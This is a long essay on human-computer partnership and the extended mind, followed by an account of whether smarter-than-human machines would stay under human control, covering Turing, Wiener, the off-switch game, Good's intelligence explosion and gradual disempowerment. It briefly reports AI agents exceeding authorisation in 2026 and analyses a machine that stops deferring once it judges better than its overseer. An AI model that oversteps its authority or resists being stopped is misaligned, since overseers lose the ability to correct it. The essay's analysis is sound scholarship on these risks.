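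Engelbart treats a trained person and that person's language, artefacts and methods as a single system, which he calls H-LAM/T, for "Human using Language, Artifacts, Methodology, in which he is Trained". Someone with a normal brain and senses who has never seen a city cannot drive through traffic or request a library book, because they lack years of training in how other people have arranged the world.

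Colleagues joked that Engelbart was looking for Ashby's "intelligence amplifier". He first rejected the term because he did not mean to make anybody's brain more intelligent, but later accepted it, taking the amplified intelligence to belong to the whole system. He also thought that changing any part of the system could alter the rest. For example, he imagined a writing machine with a stylus that copied passages from old drafts. Its owner could write thoughts in any order and rearrange them later. This would make it practical to keep more elaborate notes, and in turn to attempt more complicated work.

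Engelbart also describes an architect who designs a building on a screen about three feet across, with a computer as his "clerk". The architect chooses the layout, and the clerk shows him the building from any angle he likes. When he asks whether the windows will dazzle drivers on the road above, the clerk calculates that one of them will, between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. The computer extends the architect's thinking here, since he sets the goals and makes the final judgement, including whether the glare matters.

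### The pencil and the brick

Engelbart wanted evidence that the tools people write with affect how they think. He could not yet give anyone a better tool, so he made a worse one by tying a pencil to a brick. *Augmenting Human Intellect* reports that writing "Augmentation is fundamentally a matter of organization" took 7 seconds on a typewriter, 20 seconds in ordinary handwriting and 65 seconds with the brick. Writing in larger letters cut the time with the brick to 42 seconds.

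If every pencil had been that heavy, Engelbart argues, people would have kept different records, calculated less and experimented less with difficult ideas, so commerce and government would have developed differently. Roach quotes a later talk in which Engelbart called it happenstance that the scale of our bodies and tools lets us write as fast as we do. Butler had made a similar claim about the ape and the stick.

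Engelbart says only that the exercise gives "a little intuitive substantiation" to his hypothesis, and even that is slightly generous, because he timed writing and did not test anybody's thinking. Writing with the pencil tied to a brick took about three times as long as with the pencil alone, and typing took about a third as long. If thinking improved in step with writing speed, typists should have a large advantage over people who write by hand. It is not obvious that they do, so the harm a bad tool does to thinking may not show how much a better tool would help.

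### Tools for making tools

Engelbart recommended giving the new tools to computer programmers first, partly because a programmer can work alone and it is easy to check whether a program runs. His main reason was that the researchers were programmers themselves, so anything that helped programmers would help the researchers build the next set of tools. He compared this to lifting oneself by the bootstraps. His plan uses feedback to increase gains, unlike a steam engine's governor, which uses it to reduce errors.

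Suppose a team takes 12 months to build a set of tools, and each set makes the next one 20 per cent quicker to build. The successive times are 12, 9.6, 7.7 and 6.1 months. But if the tools speed up only half the work, and the other half is discussion and hard thought that takes as long as before, the times are 12, 10.8, 9.8 and 9.1 months and can never fall below six. The gain from bootstrapping therefore depends on how much of the work the tools can speed up, just as Licklider's gain depended on the 15 per cent.

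Engelbart had earlier planned controlled experiments with specially trained subjects. By 1962 he preferred to let four to six energetic people work freely on improving their own programming. He thought real progress would be obvious without careful measurement. If no gains were obvious after a year or so, he thought the team should become more scientific. This approach would save time, but enthusiasts would be judging their own inventions.

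### The 1968 demonstration

Engelbart presented the results in a 90-minute live session at a computer conference in San Francisco in December 1968. He showed the mouse, text with links between documents, computer graphics and video conferencing. Charles Irby, an audience member, recalls in *Doug Engelbart Introduction by Charles Irby* that he went in not knowing what to expect and was "completely blown away". The machinery was small by later standards. *A Research Center for Augmenting Human Intellect* (Engelbart and English, 1968) describes one time-sharing computer that served twelve display screens at once, with a main memory of about 65,000 24-bit words, or roughly 200 kilobytes.

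The demonstration showed that a person could work with a computer in something like the way Licklider had wanted, seeing and rearranging material on a screen. It did not show that the system improved anyone's thinking, because nobody compared the team's work with what they would have done without it. Electronic Design's *Can computers augment intelligence?* (1969) reports that the SRI researchers were using their own tools to develop the system, so the bootstrapping had at least begun. The team kept using the tools, which is some evidence of their value, though inventors have other reasons to use their own inventions.

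Many of the devices later became commonplace, but Engelbart's admirers do not regard this as success. In *A Field Guide to 'Augmenting Human Intellect'*, the Doug Engelbart Institute complains that researchers and markets took a very different course and fell far short of his proposals. One likely reason is that a company can sell a mouse much more easily than a new way of working. In *Improving Our Ability to Improve* (2002), Engelbart compares shovels with bulldozers, which are more useful for digging but take far more training to use well.

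### What people have to contribute

In the same 2002 paper, Engelbart objects that artificial intelligence, like the automatic printing of telephone bills, assumes a computer that works apart from the human. A bulldozer, he says, does not work on its own. He had driven bulldozers in mind, but an engineer might build one that needs no driver, and it would be automation in his sense however much it resembled the old machine.

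Licklider's and Engelbart's arguments both depend on people contributing something that machines lack, but neither man does much to show that people will continue to do so. Licklider claims in his summary that the partnership will think much more effectively "than man alone". His record of his working time supports this by showing how much of a scientist's day a computer might save. To prove that the partnership also does better than the computer alone, he would have to show that the person's contribution outweighs the delay and mistakes that come with it. He hardly needed to argue this in 1960, because a computer stopped whenever it met something its programmer had not foreseen. The question became harder as computers improved, and experimenters now test it directly.

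Engelbart also makes the comparison with an unaided person. He lists the human's roles in his system as policy maker, goal setter, supervisor, clerk and janitor, and he assumes that a human mind will make the key decision in solving a complex problem. If people have that role only because they decide better than machines, they could lose it as machines improve.

Engelbart's definition of augmentation includes comprehension as well as solutions, and a machine cannot comprehend something on a person's behalf. An architect who receives a finished design from a computer may have no idea why the stairs are where they are. To understand that, he still has to think for himself, however good the computer is. People therefore have a lasting reason to want tools like Engelbart's, although this doesn't give a client who only wants the building a reason to hire the architect.

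## When is a tool part of a person's mind?

Engelbart treated a trained person and that person's tools as one system, but his account does not imply that a stylus is part of its owner's mind. Some philosophers and media theorists go further and hold that a tool can be part of someone's thinking in the same sense as a piece of the brain. If they are right, human minds already include machines, and the question of whether machines will replace human minds needs restating.

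### Kapp's projected organs

Ernst Kapp, a German émigré who read Hegel in rural central Texas in the mid-nineteenth century, wrote what *Operations of Culture* calls arguably the first philosophy of technology. His *Elements of a Philosophy of Technology*, published in German in 1877, argues that people make tools by projecting their own organs outwards. The axe externalises the arm, the lens the eye and the telegraph network the nerves, as if the soul were stepping out of the body. Kapp started from a discussion at the Berlin Philosophical Society in the early 1860s, which he recounts in *Selections from Elements of a Philosophy of Technology*, a 2018 translation. One speaker said that human beings must invent a way of life where other animals have instinct, and so create themselves, down to the formation of their bodies.

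Butler had said in 1865 that people add limbs to themselves. Kapp adds that tools resemble organs, whether or not their makers noticed. This fits the lens and the eye but not the wheel, since no part of the human body turns on an axle. Calling the wheel a projection of the foot because both move people along would make any useful device a projection of whatever organ used to do its job. Resemblance also proves little about whether a tool is part of a person, since a glass eye looks much like a real one but plays no part in seeing.

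### Bateson's blind man

The British-born anthropologist Gregory Bateson relied on the flow of information instead. In *Form, Substance, and Difference*, a lecture given in 1970, Bateson (1972) asks whether a blind man tapping his way along a street with a stick begins at the handle, at his skin, or halfway up the stick. Bateson thinks these are nonsense questions. He defines a unit of information as "a difference which makes a difference". When the tip of the stick meets a kerb, the jolt differs from a tap on flat pavement. That difference travels up the stick and through the man's nerves and alters his next step, which alters what the stick meets next. An explanation of how he walks has to include this whole loop, and a boundary at the hand would leave part of it out, so Bateson concludes that the skin does not limit the mind.

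In another lecture in *Steps to an Ecology of Mind*, Bateson (1972) lists the minimum a system needs to count as a mind. It must work with differences, and these must travel round closed loops. Many of its parts must respond with their own energy, as a kicked dog does, unlike a kicked stone. It must also correct itself, which involves trial and error. On this view, a computer alone does not think, except in minor ways such as regulating its own temperature. The man, the computer and the environment think together as one system, and the lines between them are fictitious.

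Bateson accepted that a redwood forest and a coral reef meet these conditions too. He counted any elementary feedback circuit as the simplest unit of mind, so even a steam engine's governor qualifies. This definition is too broad to settle whether a person and a computer share the kind of mind that makes plans. Bateson also drew a mind's boundaries differently depending on the question. If we want to understand how the blind man eats lunch, his stick is not part of the system. That is sensible advice for choosing what to study, but it leaves no settled fact about where a person ends, and so none about whether a machine has taken that person's place. Bateson admitted that when he cut down a tree, he still thought "I" was cutting it down.

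Bateson was more helpful on who sets the goals. In a 1966 lecture he described governments that fed the supposed rules of international rivalry into computers and asked for the best next move. He thought officials would feel some temptation to obey, because following the computer would make them feel a little less responsible. But obeying also affirms the rules they fed in, and if rival governments do the same, the rules become more rigid. Bateson compared setting goals to setting a thermostat, and thought the important moments in history are those when somebody changes the setting. People could therefore check and correct a computer's work at every step and still lose the habit of asking what goal it serves.

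### McLuhan's numb users

The Canadian media theorist Marshall McLuhan thought every extension also brought a loss. "The Gadget Lover", a chapter of his *Understanding Media* (1964), retells the myth of Narcissus. In his reading, Narcissus mistook his reflection for somebody else rather than falling in love with himself, and McLuhan believed people make the same mistake about their technologies. He took from the medical researchers Hans Selye and Adolphe Jonas the idea that a body under stress protects itself by isolating the organ that troubles it. In his example, writing and money speed up trade, loads grow, and the wheel relieves the foot. The wheel then quickens the pace further, and the nervous system can bear this only by going numb.

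McLuhan's evidence for the numbness is weak. He cites the audiac, a dental device whose user turns up a noise in headphones until the drill stops hurting. This may show that a strong stimulus to one sense can mask pain, but it doesn't show that tools dull the faculties they extend. Spectacles, for example, do not dull sight. Experiments can test a narrower claim, that people lose skills they hand over to machines.

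McLuhan also reverses the usual relation between user and tool. He calls the executive the servomechanism of his clock, meaning a device that uses feedback to follow a command. In *Understanding Media* he writes that man becomes "the sex organs of the machine world, as the bee of the plant world". In his account, people enable machines to reproduce and evolve, and gain wealth in return. Butler's Erewhonian philosopher had used the bee and the red clover to make the same point in 1872.

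The remark suggests succession, since it makes machines the lineage that evolves and people their helpers. But the bee takes no orders and visits clover to feed itself and its colony. The plant also depends on the bee, as the machines in Butler's 1863 letter depend on people. McLuhan himself expected something milder than succession. In a passage that MIT's *21L.015 Introduction to Media Studies* reproduces, he calls the simulation of consciousness the final phase of the extensions of man, in which the whole of society would share in the process of knowing. He left open whether this would be good.

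### Otto's notebook

The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers gave the view its most careful statement in *The extended mind* (1998). The paper begins with the computer game Tetris, in which a player must fit falling shapes into gaps. Rotating a shape 90 degrees in the imagination takes about 1,000 milliseconds, while rotating it on the screen with a button takes about 300, including 200 to select the button. The psychologists David Kirsh and Paul Maglio, who made these estimates, found that players often press the button to find out whether a shape fits, before they have decided where to put it.

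Suppose a player had a brain implant that rotated shapes as fast as the computer does. Clark and Chalmers expect us to count the implant's work as thinking, and they see no good reason to treat the button differently. Their general rule, known as the *parity principle*, is that we should count a process outside the head as part of someone's thinking if we would readily do so were it inside.

Clark and Chalmers's best-known case concerns belief. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes new information in a notebook that he carries everywhere. He hears about the exhibition, looks up the address in his notebook, and goes to 53rd Street too. Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled the address. Clark and Chalmers say that Otto also believed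 it before he opened the notebook, because the entry does for him what memory does for her. They reject the alternative view that Otto believes only that the address is in his notebook. In their view, this adds a needless step to every explanation of what he does, just as it would be needless to explain Inga's trip by her beliefs about her memory.

If Otto had a twin whose notebook wrongly listed 51st Street, the twin would walk to 51st Street. The two could be identical from the skin inwards, so the difference between their beliefs would lie in their notebooks.

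Clark and Chalmers name four features that make Otto's case convincing. He rarely acts on matters the notebook covers without consulting it; he can easily get at the information; he accepts it automatically; and it is there because he consciously accepted it in the past. They are unsure whether the last feature is necessary, since a person might acquire beliefs subliminally. They do not claim that consciousness spreads into the notebook. In a footnote, they say their names are listed in order of their degree of belief in the central thesis.

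The philosopher Brie Gertler, a critic of the argument, separates the claim about processing from the claim about belief and considers the second more contentious. The distinction is useful because someone can accept that pencil and paper are part of doing a long multiplication and still deny that an unopened notebook contains anybody's beliefs.

### Connected or included?

The philosophers Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa object that Clark and Chalmers confuse being connected to a process with being part of it. They joke that a pencil thinks two and two make four because it is coupled to a mathematician. Lungs depend on the air around them, and a thermostat responds to a room's temperature, but the air is not part of the lungs and the room is not part of the thermostat.

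Clark replies that no single neuron thinks that two and two make four either. The claim is that a connected pencil may become part of a larger system that thinks, as a neuron is, not that the pencil itself becomes a thinker. This answers the joke but leaves open which connected things become part of the system. The parity principle cannot decide that alone, because a critic can apply it in reverse and argue that if looking something up in a book on a desk is not remembering, then a tiny book inside the skull would not be memory either.

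Adams and Aizawa therefore ask what makes a process count as thinking. Part of their answer is that thoughts have meaning in their own right, while ink has meaning only because people have agreed on how to read it. Clark replies that people also think with conventional symbols in their heads, as when they picture the overlapping circles of a Venn diagram. Critics also point out that memory works differently from a notebook. Someone who hears a list of twenty words tends to recall the first few and the last few best, while all twenty stay equally legible in a notebook.

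Much of the dispute is about how closely two things must match before they play the same role. Otto and Inga match at the level of detail that explains why someone walked to 53rd Street, but not at the level that a psychologist of memory studies. Clark and Chalmers say they are proposing how we *ought* to use the word "belief", because the wider use explains more. Their thesis is therefore partly a recommendation, to be judged by how useful it is.

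A later version of the theory, which *Enacting Media* describes as a "second wave", avoids some of this trouble by no longer requiring outside structures to resemble what the brain does. They matter because they complement what the brain can do alone. A notebook's perfect recall of twenty words then becomes a reason to count it as part of the mind. But it is easier for something to complement the brain than to match it, so the second wave needs another way to exclude the air. *The Extended Mind* (Menary, 2010) is a full volume of responses to the theory, and the debate remains unresolved.

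### An AI assistant instead of a notebook

Suppose Otto replaces the notebook with an AI assistant on his phone that keeps his notes, answers his questions and can make bookings for him. Clark's *What Generative AI Reveals About the Human Mind* (2024) compares systems such as ChatGPT with human brains and minds. How closely they resemble minds is a separate question from whether one can be part of a person's mind, since Otto's notebook did not resemble a mind at all.

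Otto can easily satisfy the condition of constant use with an assistant. An hour's outage would not trouble Clark and Chalmers, since Inga's memory is also unavailable when she is drunk or asleep. Easy access is harder to satisfy, because an assistant that composes each answer afresh may give 53rd Street one day and 51st the next, while a notebook entry stays the same. It is then hard to say what Otto believed before he asked. An answer that did not exist until he typed the question is a poor candidate for a belief, unlike the address he dictated last year.

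Requiring that a person has accepted the information in the past would draw the line in about the same place. If we drop that requirement, as Clark and Chalmers tentatively suggest, Otto may believe whatever the assistant would tell him about Peruvian tax law before he asks. They ask whether a reader believes the contents of a page before reading it, and give no firm answer.

Automatic acceptance is the awkward condition, because the assistant can be wrong. Otto can still have a belief when the answer is wrong, as the twin with the wrong address did. But careless users meet the condition more easily than careful ones. The assistant is part of Otto's mind if he believes everything it tells him, but not if he checks each answer against a map, because then he is treating it as an adviser. *Human-Centered AI Metacognition* warns that people may accept AI answers without enough checking because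 they are fluent and plausible. On Clark and Chalmers's conditions, this failure to check would help to make the assistant part of the user.

The company that owns the assistant can also change it. Clark and Chalmers answer a similar worry by pointing out that a surgeon could tamper with Inga's brain, yet she still has her belief despite that possibility. That reply works for rare accidents, but a company that revises its product every few months changes it routinely. McLuhan complained in 1964 that we had ["leased our central nervous systems to various corporations"](). If the assistant is part of Otto, updating it without his consent resembles operating on him without his consent. Clark and Chalmers accept something close to this when they suggest that interfering with someone's surroundings may sometimes be as serious as interfering with the person.

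Finally, the assistant can act, which Otto's notebook could not do. If the assistant books him a cheaper seat on a train he did not want, it would be odd to say that Otto changed his mind. Clark and Chalmers allow that a secretary or a favourite waiter might hold some of a person's beliefs, so a separate agent can apparently be part of someone's mind in one respect but not in another. *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence* (Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo, 2025) proposes the category "midtended" for work that people produce with generative AI, because it falls between creation that a person directs from within and processes that extend beyond the person. For example, a writer who accepts a program's ending to a sentence and then continues has neither wholly intended the paragraph nor merely used a tool to write it down.

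### Who recruits whom

The thesis does imply one prediction, that taking away Otto's notebook will harm him roughly as damage to her memory would harm Inga. Someone who regards the notebook as only a very useful tool would predict the same. The two would disagree even less about the future. A woman might let an assistant settle one decision in ten when she is thirty, and all of them when she is sixty. One observer could say that her mind has grown, and another that a machine has replaced it, while both accept the same record of who chose what. Clark and Chalmers's conditions favour the first observer, since by sixty the woman consults the assistant constantly and accepts its answers automatically. But if the test is whose judgement is final, the machine has taken over by then. Whether she will reach that point depends on what assistants become able to do and what people let them do, and neither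 can be predicted from the thesis.

Clark (2022), in *Extending the Predictive Mind*, proposes that the biological brain builds extended minds by predicting what would follow from different actions and choosing accordingly. Otto reaches for his notebook because his brain predicts that it will help. The brain therefore has a special role even in an extended mind, but a machine could come to fill that role. *Situating Machine Intelligence Within the Cognitive Ecology of the Internet* discusses human-extended machine cognition, in which the machine is at the centre and people are among the resources it draws on. An assistant that ran a project for months and called on its owner only to sign for deliveries would be using her much as Otto uses his notebook. The parity principle allows both arrangements equally, because it concerns only where a process takes place.

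## Would machines more intelligent than people stay under human direction?

An assistant that ran its owner's affairs with almost no help from her would still be under human direction if she could overrule it and occasionally did. Within a few years of building the first computers, mathematicians and engineers began asking whether people could keep overruling machines much more intelligent than themselves.

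### Turing's two broadcasts

Alan Turing raised this question in "Can Digital Computers Think?", a talk broadcast on BBC radio on 15 May 1951. He said that a thinking machine might think more intelligently than people do, "and then where should we be?" He thought people would feel greatly humbled as a species even if they could keep such machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments. He added that pigs or rats could in theory supersede us too, but that nobody worries about this because we have lived beside them for so long without their growing much cleverer. Turing thought the danger from machines was much closer, and that if it came at all, it would almost certainly come within a thousand years.

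In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for the BBC discussion programme *The '51 Society*, Turing (1951) assumed for the sake of argument that intelligent machines were possible. He argued that they would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", because they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He concluded that we should expect them at some stage "to take control", as in Butler's *Erewhon*.

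The first half of this argument is fairly strong. Turing had in mind machines that would start out like children and acquire their intelligence from a teacher and from experience. He noted that educating a human being takes twenty years or more, and that the person eventually dies. A machine could keep everything it had learned and pass it on, so its abilities could continue to accumulate, while each new person has to start from the beginning.

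There is almost no argument for the second half, the step from greater intelligence to control. A prime minister can dismiss her economic advisers even though they understand the economy far better than she does. In his remark about turning off the power, Turing himself assumes that people might stay in charge of machines that outthink them. The best defence of his conclusion is that a prime minister who dismisses one economist usually does so on the advice of another. If all her advisers were machines, she might still be able to dismiss them but have no independent grounds for doing so.

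Turing had described a more mundane route in a lecture to the London Mathematical Society in 1947. He divided the people who would work with the planned computer into masters, who would write its instructions, and servants, who would feed it cards. He expected the machine to take over both jobs in time. The masters would lose theirs because any technique that becomes routine can be turned into instructions, and he suspected they would resist by surrounding their work with mystery. This explains how a machine could come to run a computing laboratory, but not how it would gain control over the laboratory's purpose.

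Scholars disagree about how serious Turing was. The philosopher Jack Copeland, who edited Turing's papers, wrote in 2004 of the passages about machines taking control, "No doubt this is comic-strip stuff." The philosopher Diane Proudfoot holds in *Mocking AI Panic* (2015) that Turing was gently mocking people who feared machines, though she grants that the humour had a serious edge. Her article conflates the two talks, attaching the thousand-year estimate from one to the takeover in the other. Bernardo Gonçalves, who has closely studied Turing's irony, thinks the remarks satirised intellectuals who would sacrifice independent thought to keep their power. In his reading, Turing sincerely expected machines to surpass these people, and hoped that individuals would each educate their own machine so that power would be spread more widely.

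Gonçalves makes the stronger case on whether Turing was serious. Turing argued much the same thing every year from 1947 to 1951. In June 1949 he told *The Times* that he saw no reason why a machine should not eventually compete with the human intellect on equal terms. He added that a sonnet written by a machine would be better appreciated by another machine, and the *British Medical Journal* commented that he probably did not mean this to be taken too seriously. A friend from Cambridge recalled that Turing often mixed jest and earnestness. But the claim he repeated was that machines could rival and surpass human intelligence. He predicted that machines would take control in a talk whose premise he adopted for the sake of argument, and that prediction is hard to reconcile with Gonçalves's hopeful interpretation, since machines that have taken control have not distributed power among people.

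### Wiener's literal-minded machine

Norbert Wiener thought people could lose control of a machine even if it had no ambitions. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), published in *Science*, begins with the popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine except what its makers put in. Wiener complained that people who believed this concluded that they could always interfere with a machine's operation, and dismissed Butler's warnings.

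His counterexample was a program that played checkers (draughts), written by Arthur Samuel of IBM. Such a program scores each legal move on several factors, such as how many pieces it leaves and how freely they can move, and adds up the scores after multiplying each by a weight. After a number of games, it adjusts the weights to favour whatever has tended to win. In *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), Wiener imagines the weights for command of the board, mobility and number of pieces changing from 10:3:2 to 9:4:4. If one move scores 2, 1 and 1 on these factors and another scores 1, 2 and 3, the old weights favour the first move by 25 to 22. The programmer chose the factors, but the new weights, adjusted in light of past games, favour the second move by 29 to 26.

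Wiener reports that game-playing programs could beat the people who wrote them after 10 to 20 hours of play. Ashby had argued something similar about chess, but Wiener was more interested in what it meant for supervision. If a machine works much faster than people can follow, they may not understand what it is doing until it has finished. He compares this to a motorist whose car hits the wall before he can react. A switch to turn the machine off helps only if people know when to use it. He likens them to patients with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles may be sound but who cannot stand up because they cannot sense the position of their own bodies.

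Wiener gives the example of a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, which may bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The damage is roughly the rate of unwanted production multiplied by the delay before somebody notices. A factory that makes 10,000 bottles a day too many will have made 300,000 unwanted bottles if the owner checks every month, and 1.8 million if he checks every six months. If it overproduces ten times faster, it will make 3 million between monthly checks. People therefore have to check a faster machine more often to stay as safe as before, and their own speed limits how often they can do it.

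The factory does exactly what its owner asked. Wiener compares such machines to the magic in stories, which grants wishes literally. In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", a couple wish for £200 and receive it as compensation for the death of their son. Wiener was especially worried about a machine that learned from war games when to launch nuclear weapons. If the rules of the game did not match what a country actually wanted, the machine might win by the game's scoring while the country was destroyed. He warns that when people cannot intervene in time, they had better be sure they have given the machine "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

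In the same article, Wiener also argues by comparing machines to slaves. Masters want slaves to be intelligent enough to help and subservient enough to obey, but "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". He imagines a clever Greek philosopher enslaved by a duller Roman, and concludes that the Greek must often have dominated his master's actions. This argument is weaker, because the Greek had interests of his own before he was enslaved, and Wiener gives no reason why a machine should. It also concerns the danger of disobedience, whereas the bottle factory is dangerous because it does as it is told.

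### Samuel's refutation

Samuel replied in *Science* that September. He argued that "a machine is not a genie" and has no will, and that, barring malfunctions, nothing comes out of it that has not been put in (quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). Any intentions it seems to have, he wrote, are the programmer's own or are derived from them by rules the programmer specified. He held that anyone who thinks otherwise must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion.

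This is a good reply to the comparison with slaves, but it hardly answers the bottle factory example. The danger Wiener described comes from the "subsidiary intentions" and does not require the factory to have a will. A program with the aim of winning at checkers may derive the aim of sacrificing a piece, which its programmer never considered. If a program with the aim of making bottles derives the aim of buying up the local supply of sand, Samuel can correctly say that this followed from its instructions, but the program will still have bought sand its owner did not want.

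Samuel could answer that the mistake would then be the owner's. The engineer Robert Fano argued similarly in *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, a magazine feature that included an interview with Wiener. He compared the computer to a knife, which can be used for eating or as a weapon, and blamed irresponsible users. That settles who is at fault, but Wiener was asking whether people could stop the harm in time. Unlike a knife, which does nothing between uses, the factory also keeps working.

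Wiener returns to the dispute in *God and Golem, Inc.* He grants that in one sense the designer has built in all the machine's unexpected intelligence. But if Samuel had foreseen every habit his program would acquire, he should have had no trouble beating it, and for a time it beat him rather consistently. Wiener adds that Samuel was no expert at checkers and could win again after some further instruction. The episode shows that a programmer can lose track of what his program will do, but can catch up if he has time to study and the program stops improving while he does.

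The book also discusses "failsafe" devices, which make a machine fail harmlessly. For example, a pump that is about to break down should empty itself rather than explode. Wiener thinks such devices protect only against dangers that engineers have already recognised. He adds that people's limited technical ability used to protect them from their badly chosen aims, because they could not carry those aims very far. He also suspects that some people like machines because a machine can relieve them of responsibility for a terrible decision. If so, they may not want to intervene even when they can.

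His remedy was to keep a person inside the process. For machine translation, he proposed that the computer offer several versions of each sentence and that an expert linguist choose among them during the work, because correcting a finished text would bring in human judgement too late. He wanted doctors to use diagnostic machines in the same way. This is close to Licklider's partnership and would keep the final judgement with people, but it also makes the machine wait for them. A hospital could accept that delay, but a general who expected the enemy's computer to launch first would be under great pressure to let the machine act alone.

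In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, a draft commentary on one of Wiener's earlier papers, Samuel (1981) accuses Wiener of an "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation and calls his fears largely unjustified. In a covering letter, Samuel told the editor that he disagreed with Wiener so much that he had found it very difficult to write a satisfactory review. The draft quotes Wiener's 1952 view that machines threaten us only as a "material embodiment of our own stupidities". Samuel treats this view as complacent and Wiener's later fears as a loss of nerve, but the bottle factory fits the 1952 description well.

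Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* also counts Wiener's prophecies as failures. But they applied only to machines that learn, act quickly and are hard to interrupt, and in 1981 few such machines had been given anything important to do. In 2026 AI agents from more than one developer went beyond what people had authorised, so Samuel's verdict now looks premature.

### A machine that asks first

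A better reply to Wiener is to build machines that treat their instructions as imperfect evidence of what people want. The computer scientist Stuart Russell and colleagues analysed such a machine in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017). Suppose a program that buys stock for a shop estimates that a large order has a 90 per cent chance of being worth £10,000 to the owner and a 10 per cent chance of costing her £20,000. Ordering without asking is worth 0.9 × 10,000 − 0.1 × 20,000 = £7,000 on average. If the program asks first, and she always recognises a bad order, she will approve only a good one, so asking is worth 0.9 × 10,000 = £9,000 on average. A program that aims to benefit her, but is uncertain whether its choice will do so, therefore has a reason to let her stop it.

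That reason depends on how good her judgement is. If she makes the wrong choice one time in five, asking is worth 0.9 × 0.8 × 10,000 − 0.1 × 0.2 × 20,000 = £6,800, which is less than the £7,000 from going ahead. The program would now serve her better by not asking. So this kind of deference may disappear when the machine becomes a better judge than people, which is the case Turing was worried about. Engineers could add a rule that the program must stop when told to, whatever it calculates, but they would then need to make sure the rule survived everything the program later learned.

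### Good's intelligence explosion

The factory in Wiener's example stays the same while its owner studies it. I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, expected that machines would not stay the same for long. In the collection *The Scientist Speculates*, Good (1962) suggested that the main problem might be to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Engineers could then probably build one with the latent intelligence of a human baby at many times the cost, and one with that of the baby Newton for only a little more. They could educate this machine, teach it how it was made and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Science would then develop explosively.

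Good bases this partly on the fact that human beings took only a small part of evolutionary time to evolve. But the time evolution took is little evidence of how long engineers would need. Computers also haven't developed in the order he describes. Samuel's program could already play draughts, which Good's lizard could not, but it could do nothing that a lizard does.

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design still better ones, and this *intelligence explosion*, as he called it, would leave human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention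 people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

The definition does much of the work. From the fact that a machine designs better than people, it follows that it can make some improvement people could not. It does not follow that the improvements will come faster and faster, because each may be harder to find than the last. Suppose that every time machines double in ability, research goes *s* times as fast, but the next doubling needs *d* times as much research. Then

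time for the next doubling = (*d*/*s*) × time for the last one.

Let the first doubling take 12 months and let *s* be 2. If *d* is 1.5, each doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before, so the first four take 12, 9, 6.75 and 5.1 months. Ten doublings, which make the machines about a thousand times as able, take 45 months. If *d* is 2.5, each doubling takes a quarter longer than the last, so the first four take 12, 15, 18.75 and 23.4 months, and ten take about 33 years. In both cases machines are improving machines and research speeds up by the same factor each time, so the difference comes only from how quickly the problems get harder.

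Taken literally, the faster case leads to an infinite number of doublings within 48 months, which is impossible. Something else must eventually limit the pace, such as the time it takes to build chip factories or finish experiments. If three months of every doubling go on work that greater intelligence can't speed up, and only the other nine shrink, ten doublings take 64 months and the doubling time approaches three months. That is no longer an explosion in the strict sense, though progress would still be very fast. The model also assumes that "twice as able" has a definite meaning, but no existing scale of intelligence gives it one.

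The first machines to help with this research would probably do only part of it, so the gain would be limited in the same way as Licklider's. If they did a quarter of a company's research instantly and the rest took as long as before, the research would go only a third faster overall.

A gain of that kind also would not show whether *d* is larger than *s*. To estimate that, researchers would need to see how long successive improvements take when the number of chips and staff stays the same, but AI companies keep adding to both. If machines did a rapidly growing share of the research, one condition for Good's explosion would be closer to being met, but the explosion would not necessarily have begun.

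An intelligence explosion would not by itself remove machines from human direction. If the machines kept the goals people had given them, they would be very powerful extensions of human thought. The danger appears when Good's argument is combined with Wiener's. In the faster case, the last five of the ten doublings take less than nine months, so people who inspected the machines once a year could miss a thirty-two-fold increase in ability. Good's proviso about docility offers little reassurance, because he expects the machine to explain how to control it, and we could trust its explanation only if it were already docile.

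### Control given away in small steps

People might also lose control without any machine outwitting them. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, governments and cultures have served human interests partly because they could not function without people. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can do what these people do at lower cost, institutions will have less reason to look after them. They expect competition to push institutions to replace people with AI, because those that rely on human labour and judgement will be slower and more expensive than their rivals.

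A bank could gradually hand control of its lending to machines. At first an officer checks every decision that a program makes. The program proves more accurate than she is, so she checks one in a hundred, and then only the cases that customers complain about. Another program starts answering the complaints, and a third recommends changes to the lending rules, which the directors approve because previous changes raised profits. Each step is sensible on its own. Nobody decides that the bank should stop using human judgement, and a director who wanted to restore it might find that no one on the staff still knew how to assess a loan.

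For this to happen throughout society, machines would have to replace people in nearly everything that gives them influence. Economists have an old reason to doubt that they would, David Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage. Suppose that in an hour a machine can draft 100 contracts or give 20 lessons, while a person can draft one contract or give one lesson. The machine is faster at both, but in the time it takes to give a lesson it could draft five contracts, while the person could draft only one. So if machine time is scarce, it makes sense for the person to teach and the machine to draft.

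The principle shows that people could still do useful work, but it does not guarantee them a minimum wage. The machine gives a lesson in three minutes, so if it rents for £40 an hour, the lesson costs £2. A customer who thinks a person's hour-long lesson is equally good will pay no more than £2 for it. If the rent falls to £4 an hour, the limit is 20 pence. People paid so little would have very little bargaining power, which is what the argument is about. Some customers will pay more for a teacher because she is human, which may protect many jobs, though probably not the kind that keep a government dependent on its citizens.

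People could instead live on income from machines they own through pension funds or shares. This might make them rich, but their wealth would depend on courts and governments continuing to enforce their property rights. An owner who left every decision to an automated fund manager would also have little say in how anything runs.

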